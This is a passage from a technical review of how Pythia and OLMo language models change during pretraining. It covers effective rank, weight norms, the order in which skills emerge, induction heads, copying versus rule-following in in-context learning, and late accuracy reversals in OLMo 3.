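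Across each model's checkpoints, the correlation between SciQ accuracy and RankMe ranged from −0.64 to −0.89 for Pythia models from 1B to 12B and was −0.62 for OLMo 2 1B. The reported p-values are very small, but they are calculated as if checkpoints were independent, and neighbouring checkpoints of one run are not. Any two quantities that change steadily during training will correlate. As Li and colleagues acknowledge, these correlations do not show that compression improves the model.

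They also removed the 50 directions with the most variance from the hidden states, or kept only those 50, and tested the models on SciQ again.

| Model | Intact | Leading 50 removed | Only leading 50 kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 83.8% | 83.5% | 31.8% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 89.6% | 90.6% | 32.7% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 95.3% | 95.4% | 32.6% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 97.0% | 97.0% | 30.8% |

In both families, removing the leading directions barely changes SciQ accuracy, while keeping only those directions leaves it not far above the 25% expected from guessing. At least on SciQ, this seems to conflict with the idea that compression helps by packing useful information into the leading directions.

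### A small model that goes through the stages

To explain the sequence, Li and colleagues analysed a classifier much simpler than a language model. It multiplies each input by one matrix to get a feature vector, then multiplies that vector by a second matrix to score each class, where the classes stand for tokens. Training uses gradient descent on the same kind of loss used for language models.

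In this setting, the strength *s<sub>i</sub>* of direction *i* in the features changes at a rate of

$$\left|\frac{ds_i}{dt}\right|=\eta\,|g_i|\,s_i$$

where *η* is the learning rate and *g<sub>i</sub>* measures how closely the model's current errors line up with that direction. If two directions line up equally well with the errors, the one that is twice as strong changes twice as fast. Common classes also produce larger early updates than rare ones.

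The classifier first separates the common classes and aligns its features with its output weights. As the classifier becomes more confident about those classes, the features spread out and the effective rank rises. Because it has fewer dimensions than classes, it reuses directions that are already strong when it later learns the rare classes. The variance concentrates in those directions and the effective rank falls.

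In Li and colleagues' experiments, compression disappeared when all classes were equally common, when the number of dimensions was close to the number of classes, or when mean squared error replaced the original loss. Pythia and OLMo 2 both meet the conditions for compression, because word frequencies are very uneven and the vocabulary is many times larger than the hidden state. So the explanation gives a reason to expect the same order of stages under both recipes.

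The derivation assumes that the features are a linear function of the input, that learning about one example does not affect the features of another, and that the two matrices start out balanced. A Transformer meets none of these conditions exactly. The derivation also does not include a changing learning rate or explain a second expansion. A direct test would be to train language models on text with more even word frequencies and check whether compression weakens. Chan and colleagues weakened the early word-frequency stage with a similar change to the data.

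### Does effective rank predict performance?

Comparisons between separately trained models do not support the idea that a lower rank is a sign of a better model, as it might be if compression made models better. In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained 108 OLMo-style models with 4 to 75 million non-embedding parameters on 8 to 128 billion tokens of the Pile. They varied the batch size, weight decay and learning rate, and decayed the learning rate to 0%, 1% or 10% of its peak.

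They mostly measured the rank of the unembedding matrix. Models with a higher rank generally had a lower loss, but there were many exceptions. Among 28-million-parameter models with a loss near 5, the rank ranged from 40% to 80% of its maximum. Some poor models had a high rank, especially those trained on little data with large batches. The worst models were trained with very high learning rates and what the paper calls strong annealing, but they did not have the lowest ranks. Low rank alone also doesn't explain why some small models get worse late in training.

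Larger batches consistently raised the rank without always improving the model. Low weight decay sharply reduced the rank and affected performance inconsistently. Most OLMo 2 models use larger batches than Pythia, so a difference in unembedding rank between them could come from batch size rather than longer training.

Kulkarni and colleagues' main measure differs from Li and colleagues' because it describes the unembedding instead of the hidden states, and because it uses singular values, whose squares correspond to the eigenvalues in RankMe. For example, singular values of 2 and 1 give shares of 67% and 33%, while their squares give 80% and 20%. Kulkarni and colleagues also measured the last layer's hidden states. The rank of these states varied little between training settings, had little connection with the unembedding's rank and did not explain differences in performance.

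These results are consistent with the three stages, because rank can rise and fall in every run and still be a poor way to compare finished models. But they weaken the case for RankMe as a general measure of quality. Most of the comparisons use finished models, so they provide little evidence about what annealing does to the hidden states during a run.

In *MobileLLM-R1* (2025), a paper on reasoning models with under a billion parameters, higher peak learning rates gave a higher RankMe but almost the same MMLU score at the end of pretraining. After mid-training, the models with higher learning rates scored better. RankMe may have reflected an advantage that MMLU did not yet show, but the learning rate could also have separately caused the higher RankMe and the better later scores. Higher rank accompanied better performance here, the reverse of what Li and colleagues found within single runs.

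### Weights that shrink during training

Weight size is a simpler property to follow, and here an older finding reversed. In earlier work on T5, a Google language model, Merrill and colleagues had found that the weights kept growing even as the loss levelled off. Merrill (2024), in *Investigating pretraining dynamics and stability with OLMo checkpoints*, repeated the measurement on OLMo 7B 0724, a predecessor of OLMo 2. He left out the embeddings and calculated two averages over the other *n* weights:

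$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|w_i|\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i^2}$$

Both fell throughout pretraining. Merrill lists weight decay, the learning-rate schedule, the optimizer and model size as possible reasons for the difference from T5, but does not test them separately.

Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step, while the training updates tend to make the weights larger. If *u* is the update before multiplication by the learning rate *η*, *λ* is the strength of weight decay, and updates are on average at right angles to the weights, the two effects balance when

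$$\|w\|^2\approx\frac{\eta\,\|u\|^2}{2\lambda}$$

A lower learning rate then gives smaller weights, so part of the decline in OLMo could come from its schedule. This is a simple approximation, and the weights need many steps to reach the balance. Measuring the weights at a constant learning rate would show how much of the decline remains.

Smaller weights can also affect learning, because an update of the same size changes them by a larger proportion. *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compares runs with and without weight decay under a WSD schedule. The run with weight decay finished with the higher loss when only the last 10% of the run was annealed, but with the lower loss when annealing lasted longer. The benefit of weight decay had built up earlier, hidden by noise from the larger relative updates.

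In OLMo 7B 0724, a few weights also moved in the opposite direction to the average, with the largest moving further from the median as training went on. Merrill found a similar pattern in the activations, the numbers the layers compute from a text. Their typical size fell in most layers, but a few unusually large ones emerged, especially in the early layers. A uniform decrease would leave RankMe unchanged, but a few large values that differ between texts would lower it. Weight size and effective rank therefore need separate measurements. Merrill's result may not hold for OLMo 2, which uses a different normalisation.

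## The order in which skills appear

Pythia and the OLMo models learn simple skills in a broadly similar order. For example, they can copy a word before they can make it plural, and they can do both before they can translate it. The timing is less certain. Some skills appear after about the same number of tokens in both families, but that number can change by a factor of ten or more depending on how researchers elicit the skill.

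### Ninety-one small tasks

In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested what they call the implicit curriculum hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, models learn skills in a stable order during pretraining and do not learn a skill before the simpler skills it builds on.

The study used 91 tasks, 53 simple and 38 composite. The simple tasks include copying a string, capitalising a letter, turning "run" into "running", naming a country's capital, translating a word and adding numbers. The composite tasks chain such operations, for example turning "run" into "RUNNING", or translating "hello" into Spanish and spelling it backwards. An answer counts as correct only if it matches the expected answer exactly.

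The models were four sizes of Pythia, three sizes of OLMo 2, OLMo 3 7B, and two 7B models from LLM360. Of the LLM360 models, Amber trained mainly on ordinary text and Crystal on a mix with much more code. A task's emergence time is the first checkpoint where accuracy passes a threshold, 80% in the main analysis. Copying and simple pronoun questions emerged first, followed by changing between capital and small letters, then plurals and verb forms, then translation, and finally a long tail of harder tasks.

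### Comparing two orders

Liu and colleagues compared the models with Spearman's rank correlation, which uses only each task's position in the order:

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here *n* is the number of tasks and *d<sub>i</sub>* is the difference between task *i*'s positions in the two models. The result is 1 for identical orders, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. In this form the formula assumes no ties. A made-up example with five tasks:

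| Task | Position in model A | Position in model B | *d*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Capital letters | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Plurals | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Translation | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Two-step arithmetic | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 2, so *ρ* = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. If model B had instead swapped plurals with arithmetic, *ρ* would be 0.6. Model B could take ten times as many tokens as model A to learn each task and *ρ* would not change, so a high correlation is no evidence that the two models learn tasks at similar points in training.

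Across all 45 pairs of models, the correlations ranged from 0.64 to 0.93, with a mean of 0.81. These are the pairs that combine Pythia with an OLMo model:

| | Pythia-410M | Pythia-1.4B | Pythia-2.8B | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.85 |

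These 16 pairs average 0.77, not far below the 0.82 among the Pythia models. Size seems to matter more than family, since OLMo 2 1B agrees better with Pythia-1.4B (0.92) than with OLMo 2 13B (0.72). The low figure for OLMo 2 13B and Pythia-410M is therefore poor evidence that the newer recipe reorders skills.

Annealing probably doesn't explain the shared order, because OLMo 2 7B's learning rate stays near its peak throughout the trillion tokens that Liu and colleagues covered. The data mix doesn't seem to matter much either, since the orders for Amber and Crystal correlate at 0.87.

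Changing the order of the training data also leaves the broad stages of training unchanged. In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) retrained Pythia models of 14 to 410 million parameters on data sorted in three ways, including by word frequency and by the age at which people learn the words. These models went through the same sequence of stages as models trained on randomly ordered data. The experiment tracked these general stages rather than individual skills.

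### Tasks that neither model learns

The correlations probably overstate how similar the orders are. Liu and colleagues place all the tasks a model never learns together at the end of its order, so if two models fail the same tasks, those tasks get the same rank in both orders. If two models failed the same half of the tasks and learned the rest in unrelated orders, their rank correlation, calculated with ties, would still be about 0.86. If they failed the same quarter, it would be about 0.57.

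Some of the 91 tasks clearly belong in this group. Twelve composite tasks end with spelling a word backwards, and accuracy on these usually stayed at zero throughout training. A correlation of 0.8 is therefore good evidence that the same tasks are easy or hard for two models, but weaker evidence about the order in which they learn the tasks that both models learn.

Agreement also depends on what counts as learning a task. Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis with relative thresholds, which count a task as learned when the model reaches a given fraction of its own best score. The averages below come from their correlations for individual pairs and exclude Pythia-2.8B.

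| A task counts as learned at | All 36 pairs | Pythia with OLMo | Within Pythia | Within OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% accuracy | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| 80% accuracy, three checkpoints in a row | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Half of the model's best score | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| 80% of the model's best score | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

The correlation between the order in which skills appear in Pythia-1.4B and the order in OLMo 2 13B depends on when a skill counts as having appeared. It is 0.72 if the threshold is 50% accuracy, but 0.09, which is indistinguishable from chance, if the threshold is half of the best score.

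Liu and colleagues argue that relative thresholds are misleading for weak models. A model that never gets more than 10% of translations right passes the halfway mark at 5%, long before it can translate, while a model that ends at 90% has to reach 45%. This is a fair reason to prefer a fixed threshold. However, relative thresholds also separate tasks that a fixed threshold leaves tied as unlearned, because a model with any success on a task passes the halfway mark at some point. Part of the drop may therefore come from removing ties that had raised the original figures.

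Changing the threshold from 50% accuracy to half of the best score hardly lowers the correlation within Pythia, but it lowers the correlation between Pythia and OLMo by more than half. All Pythia models share one training length and data order, so their best scores come at similar points. An OLMo model can keep improving for much longer, which raises its best score and means it reaches half of that score later. The order in which models become able to do tasks seems to carry over from Pythia, but the way their progress on each task is spread over the run does not.

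### Coarse checkpoints and small tests

Liu and colleagues tested about 20 checkpoints per model and report a spacing of roughly 20 billion tokens, but 20 checkpoints spread evenly over a trillion tokens would be 50 billion apart. With either spacing, skills that appear in the first 10 billion tokens all show up at the same checkpoint, so their order can't be determined.

Some of the tests are also very short. The basic arithmetic test has ten questions, and a model that gets 70% of such questions right in the long run has about a 38% chance of scoring at least 80% on ten of them. Luck can therefore shift the point at which a skill seems to appear by a checkpoint or more.

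The study covers about a quarter of OLMo 2 7B's pretraining and none of its mid-training, so it could miss skills that appear late, such as OLMo 2 13B's use of true values in Chan and colleagues' comparison task.

### When the harder task comes first

The second part of the hypothesis, that composite tasks do not appear before their components, held in 54 of 76 cases. If the order were random, a task with two components would appear last about a third of the time, or in about 25 cases. The observed count is well above that, but it includes ties as successes, and ties are common with so few checkpoints.

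The composite task came before one of its components in 19 of the 22 exceptions, and before both in the other three. Those three all involve giving a first letter. The simple version of that task asks for the first letter of a whole sentence, while the composite versions use single words, so the "component" may be harder. Some composites also have a shortcut. For example, "hello" and its Spanish translation, "hola", both start with *h*, so a model can give the right letter without translating. These exceptions may reflect the design of the tasks more than how models learn.

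The models' hidden states also carry some information about the order. For each task, Liu and colleagues averaged the hidden states from correctly answered prompts, then predicted a composite task's learning curve from the curves of tasks with similar averages. The squared correlation between predicted and actual curves averaged 0.81 for Pythia-12B and 0.77 for OLMo 2 7B. High values are easy to get on this measure because most of the curves rise and it ignores a constant error in their height. When they predicted from simple tasks alone, the average error grew by 13.5 percentage points, so knowing how a model learns the components is not enough to predict accurately when it learns the combination.

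### Grammar and word forms, dated in tokens

Studies with more closely spaced checkpoints can show when a few of the early skills appear. Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier (2026), in *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations*, tested OLMo 2 7B at ten checkpoints, each trained on roughly 2.5 times as many tokens as the one before. One of their tests uses 67,000 pairs of sentences, such as "Whose hat should Tonya wear?" and "Whose should Tonya wear hat?", and counts how often the model gives the grammatical one a higher probability.

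The score rose sharply at around 10 billion tokens, and the text the model wrote became grammatical between 5 and 13 billion tokens. The model learned to match brackets earlier, and learned school science and commonsense reasoning later. It also learned French and Chinese grammar later than English grammar, as expected for a model trained mostly on English.

Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier note that the figure of 10 billion tokens is consistent with earlier findings on Pythia. In their own tests of Pythia-2.8B and Pythia-6.9B, they again found that as the models learned grammar, the models' hidden states became better at predicting scans of the left half of a listener's brain than of the right.

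The model families differ more in the word-form test of Shirin Abkenar and colleagues. The preference for correct forms levelled off by 10 billion tokens in Pythia, but only between 10 and 100 billion in OLMo 3 7B.

| | Pythia | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for grammatical sentences rises | About 10 billion tokens | About 10 billion tokens (OLMo 2 7B) |
| The same in training steps | 4,800 | 2,400 |
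| The same as a share of pretraining | 3% | 0.3% |
| Preference for correct word forms levels off | 1–10 billion tokens | 10–100 billion tokens (OLMo 3 7B) |
| The same in training steps | 480–4,800 | 2,400–24,000 |
| The same as a share of pretraining | 0.3–3% | 0.2–2% |

Grammar appears after a similar number of tokens across models, but performance on word forms levels off at a similar share of the training run. The grammar result deserves more weight because the word-form test has only 32 handwritten items, and some are flawed. For example, every model preferred "my" to "mine" after "This book is", probably because "This book is my" can continue with "favourite". Each range for when word forms level off also spans a factor of ten, and the ranges meet at 10 billion tokens, so the true token counts could be close.

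Both families settled on word forms before their word vectors stopped changing, which Shirin Abkenar and colleagues interpret as learning form before meaning. But a model could use a word correctly while its vector is still changing, so this order is less certain than the timing of either measure alone.

They also gave the models puzzles, such as finding the one word that goes with "print", "berry" and "bird" (the answer is "blue"). Both Pythia and OLMo 3 did poorly, often preferring words that merely occur near the clues in ordinary text. The timing of skills like this can't be compared, because there is no point in training when they appear in either family.

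### Dates that depend on the method

All these tests ask what a model does without further training. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, asked what each checkpoint could do with some help. They compared three kinds:

- two worked examples in the prompt, with no change to the model
- a shift adapter, which adds one trained vector per layer to the hidden states, the same for every input
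- LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that adds a small trained update to the weight matrices and can therefore change each input differently

One experiment tested whether adapters trained on 160 questions could make the models answer ordinary questions in languages with non-Latin scripts, such as Thai or Bengali. A script counted if the model used it in most of its answers to new questions. The table gives the number of scripts that counted, out of 42 for OLMo 2 7B and 40 for Pythia-12B. Ranges cover repeated runs or, in the last row for each model, several checkpoints.

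| Model and training tokens | Two examples | Shift adapter | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B, 1 billion | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OLMo 2 7B, 9 billion | 16 | 5–6 | 40–41 |
| OLMo 2 7B, 105 billion and later | 30–41 | 33–42 | 40–42 |
| Pythia-12B, 2.1 billion | 0 | 0 | 39–40 |
| Pythia-12B, 16.8 billion | – | 19–22 | 39–40 |
| Pythia-12B, 54.5 billion | – | 30–34 | 39–40 |
| Pythia-12B, 170 billion and later | 24–37 | 32–39 | 39–40 |

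With a shift adapter, Pythia-12B reached about half of its scripts at 17 billion tokens, and OLMo 2 7B reached half at 21 billion. With LoRA, Pythia-12B reached nearly all of them by 2.1 billion. The method therefore affects the timing far more than the model family does. The comparison between families is rough, because the OLMo adapters were trained on answers from OLMo 2's instruction-tuned version and the Pythia adapters on answers from a Llama model.

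The choice of examples in the prompt also matters. In a second set of runs with different examples, OLMo 2 7B managed only 17 to 21 scripts after training on 105 billion tokens.

Early success with LoRA doesn't mean that the model already had the skill, since LoRA training can also add it. To check, Gröger and colleagues replaced the LoRA update with its average over many inputs, so that every input received the same update. In OLMo 2 7B, the averaged update produced none of the scripts at 9 billion tokens and 37 to 40 of them at 105 billion. They conclude that the ability formed between these two points, and that the earlier LoRA had supplied something the model lacked.

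The Pythia result supports this reading. At 2.1 billion tokens, the model has not yet reached the point where its English grammar improves sharply, so it is unlikely to write good Thai. The test checks the script and rejects very short or repetitive answers, but it does not check whether an answer makes sense.

On standard question sets, the gap between a checkpoint's performance unaided and with help lasts much longer. Gröger and colleagues trained adapters for 17 such tasks at 15 checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B. At 9 billion tokens, the adapters helped on only three tasks, all of which involved simple sorting of texts by topic or sentiment. By 449 billion, they helped on all but a set of algebra problems. At that point, the model scored 71% on HellaSwag with a shift adapter but only 28% unaided, barely above the 26% it would get by always giving the most common answer. Someone testing only the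 unaided model would have dated this skill hundreds of billions of tokens too late.

The question format has a similar effect. Even the finished base model scored only 44% on HellaSwag unaided in this experiment, but it scored 83.8% when Walsh and colleagues evaluated it.

Mid-training narrowed the gap between OLMo 2 7B's scores with and without a shift adapter. Over one 50-billion-token run, the model's average unaided score on the 17 tasks rose from 56% to 61%, while its score with the adapter rose from 72% to 73%. On these tasks, mid-training mostly made existing abilities easier to bring out. The 17 tasks do not include GSM8K, where mid-training had its largest effect.

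## Learning from examples in the prompt: copying, rules and late reversals

In-context learning is a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. When a new question resembles one of the examples, the model can copy from that example or apply the rule behind all of them, and on most tests both give the same answer. Tests that separate the two show that Pythia mostly copies. OLMo 2 7B also copies at first, but shifts towards applying the rule after training on more tokens than Pythia was trained on. On some tests, OLMo 3 32B keeps switching between following a surface pattern and doing the real task, even after trillions of training tokens.

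### Induction heads

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) measures in-context learning broadly, by how much lower a model's loss is on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. In models with at least two layers, this gap stayed below 0.15 until about 2.5 billion tokens of training, reached roughly 0.4 by 5 billion, and then stopped growing. A gap of 0.4 means the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th token as at the 50th.

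They traced the jump to induction heads. An attention head is a part of a layer that carries information from earlier tokens to the current one. An induction head works with a head in an earlier layer that records, at each token, which token came before it. The induction head uses these records to find where the current token last occurred, and raises the probability of the token that followed it there.

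In the opening of *Harry Potter*, for example, models became better after the jump at completing "Dursleys", a name that recurs. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

In small models, in-context learning fell sharply when Olsson and colleagues switched off the induction heads. One-layer models cannot form these heads, and they showed no jump in in-context learning until a change to the architecture let each position also use the previous token. For large models, there is evidence only that the heads and the jump appear together. The learning rate schedule did not change at the time of the jump, so it is unlikely to be the cause. Olsson and colleagues also warn that the mechanism behind in-context learning may change later in training even if the gap in loss between early and late tokens stays constant.

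When induction heads form depends on the batch. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained small GPT-2 models with different batch sizes and context lengths. They fed each checkpoint a random sequence twice and measured how much attention the heads paid to the token that induction would pick out. The number of training tokens at which this attention began to rise was approximately

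$$N \approx e^{13.26}\,B^{0.63}\,C^{0.38}$$

where *B* is the number of sequences in a batch and *C* is the context length in tokens. Model size made no significant difference, and the formula also fitted Pythia models of up to 7 billion parameters. Applying it to both families gives these estimates:

| Model | *B* | *C* | Predicted start | Nearest public checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 1,024 | 2,048 | Step 390 (0.8 billion tokens) | Steps 256 and 512 |
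| OLMo 2 1B | 512 | 4,096 | Step 330 (0.7 billion tokens) | Steps 0 and 1,000 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1,024 | 4,096 | Step 250 (1.1 billion tokens) | Steps 150 and 600 |

The OLMo 2 figures are rough because the 7B model's batches contain twice as many tokens as any that Aoyama and colleagues tested, and the formula ignores the learning rate, which rises more slowly in OLMo 2 than in Pythia. If the figures are about right, induction heads form in OLMo 2 between public checkpoints. Aoyama and colleagues used Pythia because the first OLMo's earliest checkpoint, at 4 billion tokens, probably comes too late to show the heads forming.

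### Copying before composition

*From Copying to Composition* uses a task in which copying and following the rule give different answers. In one prompt, the ending *-or* means big, *-il* small, *-um* one and *-nak* many. The prompt shows each ending on its own and three of the four combinations, including "big one zud" as *zud-or-um*. The model must then give the form for "big many wug". The rule gives *wug-or-nak*, while copying the endings of the nearest example gives *wug-or-um*. Words and endings change in every prompt, so a model can't have memorised the answer.

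The simplest measure compares the probabilities of the two answers:

$$P(\text{copy})=\frac{p_{\text{copied}}}{p_{\text{copied}}+p_{\text{correct}}}$$

If a model gives the copied form a probability of 6% and the correct one 2%, *P*(copy) is 0.75. One stricter measure is how often the correct form ranks first among the four possible combinations, where chance is 25%. Another is how often the model writes the correct form when given no candidates.

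| Finished model | *P*(copy) | Correct form ranks first | Model writes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.75 | 5% | 1% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.83 | 3% | 1% |
| Pythia-12B | 0.80 | 7% | 3% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.58 | 11% | 1% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.21 | 69% | 30% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.16 | 79% | 33% |

Pythia scores far below chance because the copied form usually wins. To see which part of the prompt drives the choice, the researchers blocked the model's attention to one part at a time and measured the change in *m*, the logarithm of *p*<sub>correct</sub>/*p*<sub>copied</sub>. They then compared two effects:

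$$D=|\Delta m_{\text{example}}|-|\Delta m_{\text{request}}|$$

The first is the effect of blocking the conflicting ending in the nearest example (*-um*), and the second is the effect of blocking the word that calls for a different ending ("many"). When *D* is positive, the example has more influence than "many". In Pythia-2.8B, blocking the example's ending is enough to make the correct form the preferred one.

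Across checkpoints, the two families begin alike.

| Event | Pythia-1.4B | OLMo 2 7B | OLMo 2 7B learning rate, % of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the new word before adding endings | 4 billion tokens | 11 billion | 100 |
| Gives the right ending for size | 54 billion | 76 billion | 100 |
| Gives the right ending for number | Not reached | 338 billion | 99 |
| Request outweighs the nearest example | Not reached | 336–630 billion | 99–97 |
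| Correct form ranks first more often than chance | Not reached | 1.5–1.8 trillion | 82–75 |
| Writes the correct form in 15% of cases | Not reached | 3.6 trillion | 26 |

The second and third rows use size and number as examples of the first and second features in a prompt. Everything in the table that Pythia-1.4B fails to do happens in OLMo 2 7B after 300 billion tokens, the point where Pythia's run ends. Too little training is therefore a plausible explanation for Pythia-6.9B and Pythia-12B. It is a poor explanation for Pythia-1.4B, because OLMo 2 1B never reached the last three events in a pretraining run 13 times as long. A small model may need a different kind of training. Pythia-1.4B did not learn the rule from ordinary text, but it did when the researchers fine-tuned it directly on the task, ranking the correct form first over 90% of the time within 50 steps of 32 prompts.

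Copying is only one obstacle, and weakening it does not give the model a way to build the new form. The researchers replaced the outputs of the 16 strongest induction heads in Pythia-2.8B with outputs from other prompts. When the rest of the word was supplied, the model then chose the correct next ending 49% of the time, up from 18%. But it wrote the whole correct form only 11% of the time, up from 5%.

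The learning rate schedule probably does not cause the shift from example to request. In OLMo 2 7B, the shift came while the rate was still near its peak. SmolLM3 made this shift by 1.9 trillion tokens and first ranked the correct form above chance at 4.1 trillion, both during its long period at a constant rate. The evidence against the schedule as a cause is weaker for writing the correct form, because OLMo 2 7B learned to do this late, when its rate had dropped to about a quarter of the peak.

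The timing also depends on the version of the task. When codes and symbols replaced the made-up words and endings, OLMo 2 7B passed chance at about 143 billion tokens, a tenth as many as with the made-up words. This was roughly when the request began to outweigh the example, so there was no long delay between the two events. Pythia-2.8B also slightly favours the correct answer in this version, with a *P*(copy) of 0.38, so its tendency to copy on the made-up words does not extend to every prompt.

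The early mid-training gain mentioned above for OLMo 2 7B was on the made-up words. The score rose from 53% to 64% within 5 billion tokens, and the released average reached 69%. At the same three points, the model wrote the correct form on 17%, 22% and 30% of prompts. By 5 billion tokens the learning rate had fallen by only a tenth since the start of mid-training, so annealing had hardly begun. The new data is therefore a likely cause of the early gain, but no run continued on the old data for comparison. The score also dipped to 55% at 17 billion tokens, so part of the first jump could be ordinary variation between checkpoints.

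### Extending a property to similar things

People who hear that robins have a certain kind of bone expect sparrows, but not whales, to have it too. Psychologists call this property induction, and it isn't directly related to induction heads. *Latent Taxonomies* (Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models learn to do the same, using both Pythia and OLMo 2.

They invented eight creatures and arranged them in a family tree, so that close relatives share more properties. The tree itself never appears in the text, which contains only sentences about single creatures, such as "hodger gruffres branely". They resumed training from a public checkpoint on its original data and added a few of these sentences to every batch for 5,000 steps. One creature had an extra property that the text never mentioned for its closest relative. The test compares the probability of that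 property for the relative with the probability of properties that belong to more distant creatures:

$$\text{advantage}=\log p(\text{close relative's property})-\overline{\log p(\text{distant creatures' properties})}$$

The advantage became positive in both families. It disappeared when the creatures shared no properties, so the models had used shared properties to identify which creatures belong together.

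Later checkpoints generally learned this more strongly than earlier ones, in Pythia-160M from step 0 to 143,000 and in OLMo 2 1B from step 0 to 1.9 million. Sobotka and colleagues used one fixed learning rate for all Pythia checkpoints and another for all OLMo 2 checkpoints, so differences in the rate during the test can't explain the trend. Training at a low rate before the test could still have affected the weights, but few findings in this area control for the schedule even this much.

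The comparison of model sizes is less well controlled. Larger models showed a smaller advantage, and Sobotka and colleagues suggest that they memorise the separate facts so fast that they gain less from grouping the creatures. But each model kept the learning rate of its original run, and larger Pythia models have lower rates, which could explain some of the difference. OLMo 2 1B and 7B have more similar rates, and the larger model again showed a smaller advantage, but two models are weak evidence of a trend.

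Pythia-1B and OLMo 2 1B, trained only on the shared properties, also applied the groups to new information in a prompt. When a property first appeared there, they extended it to the closest relative. When the prompt implied a different grouping, they came to follow the prompt as the number of examples grew. Neither result lasted once training no longer included sentences about the creatures, and the advantage faded within a few hundred steps.

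### Late reversals in OLMo 3 and Apertus

That fading followed a deliberate change in the data. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, found much larger reversals in normal pretraining runs, where the data mix stayed the same. They tested OLMo 3 at 7 and 32 billion parameters and Apertus at 8 and 70 billion, and left out mid-training checkpoints.

One prompt used by Wen, Wu and colleagues contains 32 correctly solved arithmetic problems whose answers run in order from 1 to 32, starting with 8 − 7 = 1 and 1 + 1 = 2. The next question is 68 − 62. A model that continues the sequence answers 33, and one that does the subtraction answers 6. They compared the probabilities of the two answers on 494 such questions.

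| OLMo 3 32B, training tokens | Questions where the correct answer wins |
|---|---|
| 2.17 trillion | 81% |
| 2.19 trillion | 0% |
| 2.21 trillion | 81.7% |

The model scored 0% because it followed the sequence on every question. If it had lost the ability and were guessing, it would have scored about 50%. Each change took about 20 billion tokens, less than half a percent of the run.

Similar swings appeared on other tests. In one, the examples in the prompt label good film reviews "negative" and bad ones "positive", and the model has to follow the reversed labels. Another gives 90 unremarkable facts about Hitler without naming him. From 2 trillion tokens on, OLMo 3 32B identified him about 90% of the time, but its accuracy on follow-up questions, such as the name of his doctor, ranged from 20% to 95% between neighbouring checkpoints. Smaller models more often kept following the surface pattern.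 On a letter-counting test where all the examples had the same answer, OLMo 3 7B's accuracy stayed near 0% throughout pretraining.

Fine-tuning results can also differ from one checkpoint to the next. After the same training on insecure code, some checkpoints chose harmful answers to unrelated questions more often, and others slightly less often.

Apertus also swings, despite its long period at a constant learning rate, so the swings do not require a falling rate. But its public checkpoints, a little over 40 across 15 trillion tokens, are too far apart to show whether the changes are as quick as in OLMo 3.

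### What could cause the swings

Wen, Wu and colleagues tested several explanations. Evaluation noise is the easiest to dismiss, because scores on ten ordinary datasets were stable across the same checkpoints, and chance error on 494 questions is about two percentage points, far too small to explain a difference of 81 points.

The choice of metric could also exaggerate a change, since a small shift in probability can turn a right answer into a wrong one. They therefore plotted the difference between the probabilities of the correct and incorrect answers, and the swings remained. This rules out tiny shifts as the cause, but moderate ones can still look dramatic. If the log-odds of the correct answer fell from +1 to −1 on every question, accuracy would drop from 100% to 0%, and the difference in probability from +0.46 to −0.46. The questions could easily move together because they all share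 one format and one tempting pattern. Changes of this size are not unusual. In *From Copying to Composition*, the effect of the request on OLMo 2 7B's log-odds varied between 2.9 and 5.3 after the first trillion tokens, and the request still outweighed the example at all those checkpoints. A plot of log-odds for OLMo 3 would show whether its swings are sudden changes or a gradual drift past the point where both answers are equally likely.

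A third possibility is that the weights bounce around at a high learning rate, as in the river valley picture. Wen, Wu and colleagues took one more training step from a checkpoint, on randomly chosen text, and the answers barely changed even at a learning rate of 0.01. This rules out instability from one step to the next. But if OLMo 3 32B uses batches as large as OLMo 2 32B's, about 2,400 steps separate the checkpoints in the table, and small random movements can add up over that many steps.

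Averaging the weights of five consecutive checkpoints reduced the swings but did not remove them, as we would expect if bouncing explains part of the effect. A stronger test would be to run a cooldown from each of the three checkpoints in the table, all on the same data, because annealing should remove the bouncing and leave any deeper difference.

Their explanation is that general mechanisms compete for limited capacity with simple ones that the model learned early, and that the text in each stretch of training may determine which wins. The competition part is plausible, because OLMo 3 32B can hardly have forgotten subtraction and relearned it within 40 billion tokens, especially as its scores on ordinary maths problems stayed level. More likely, both answers remained available and their relative strength changed.

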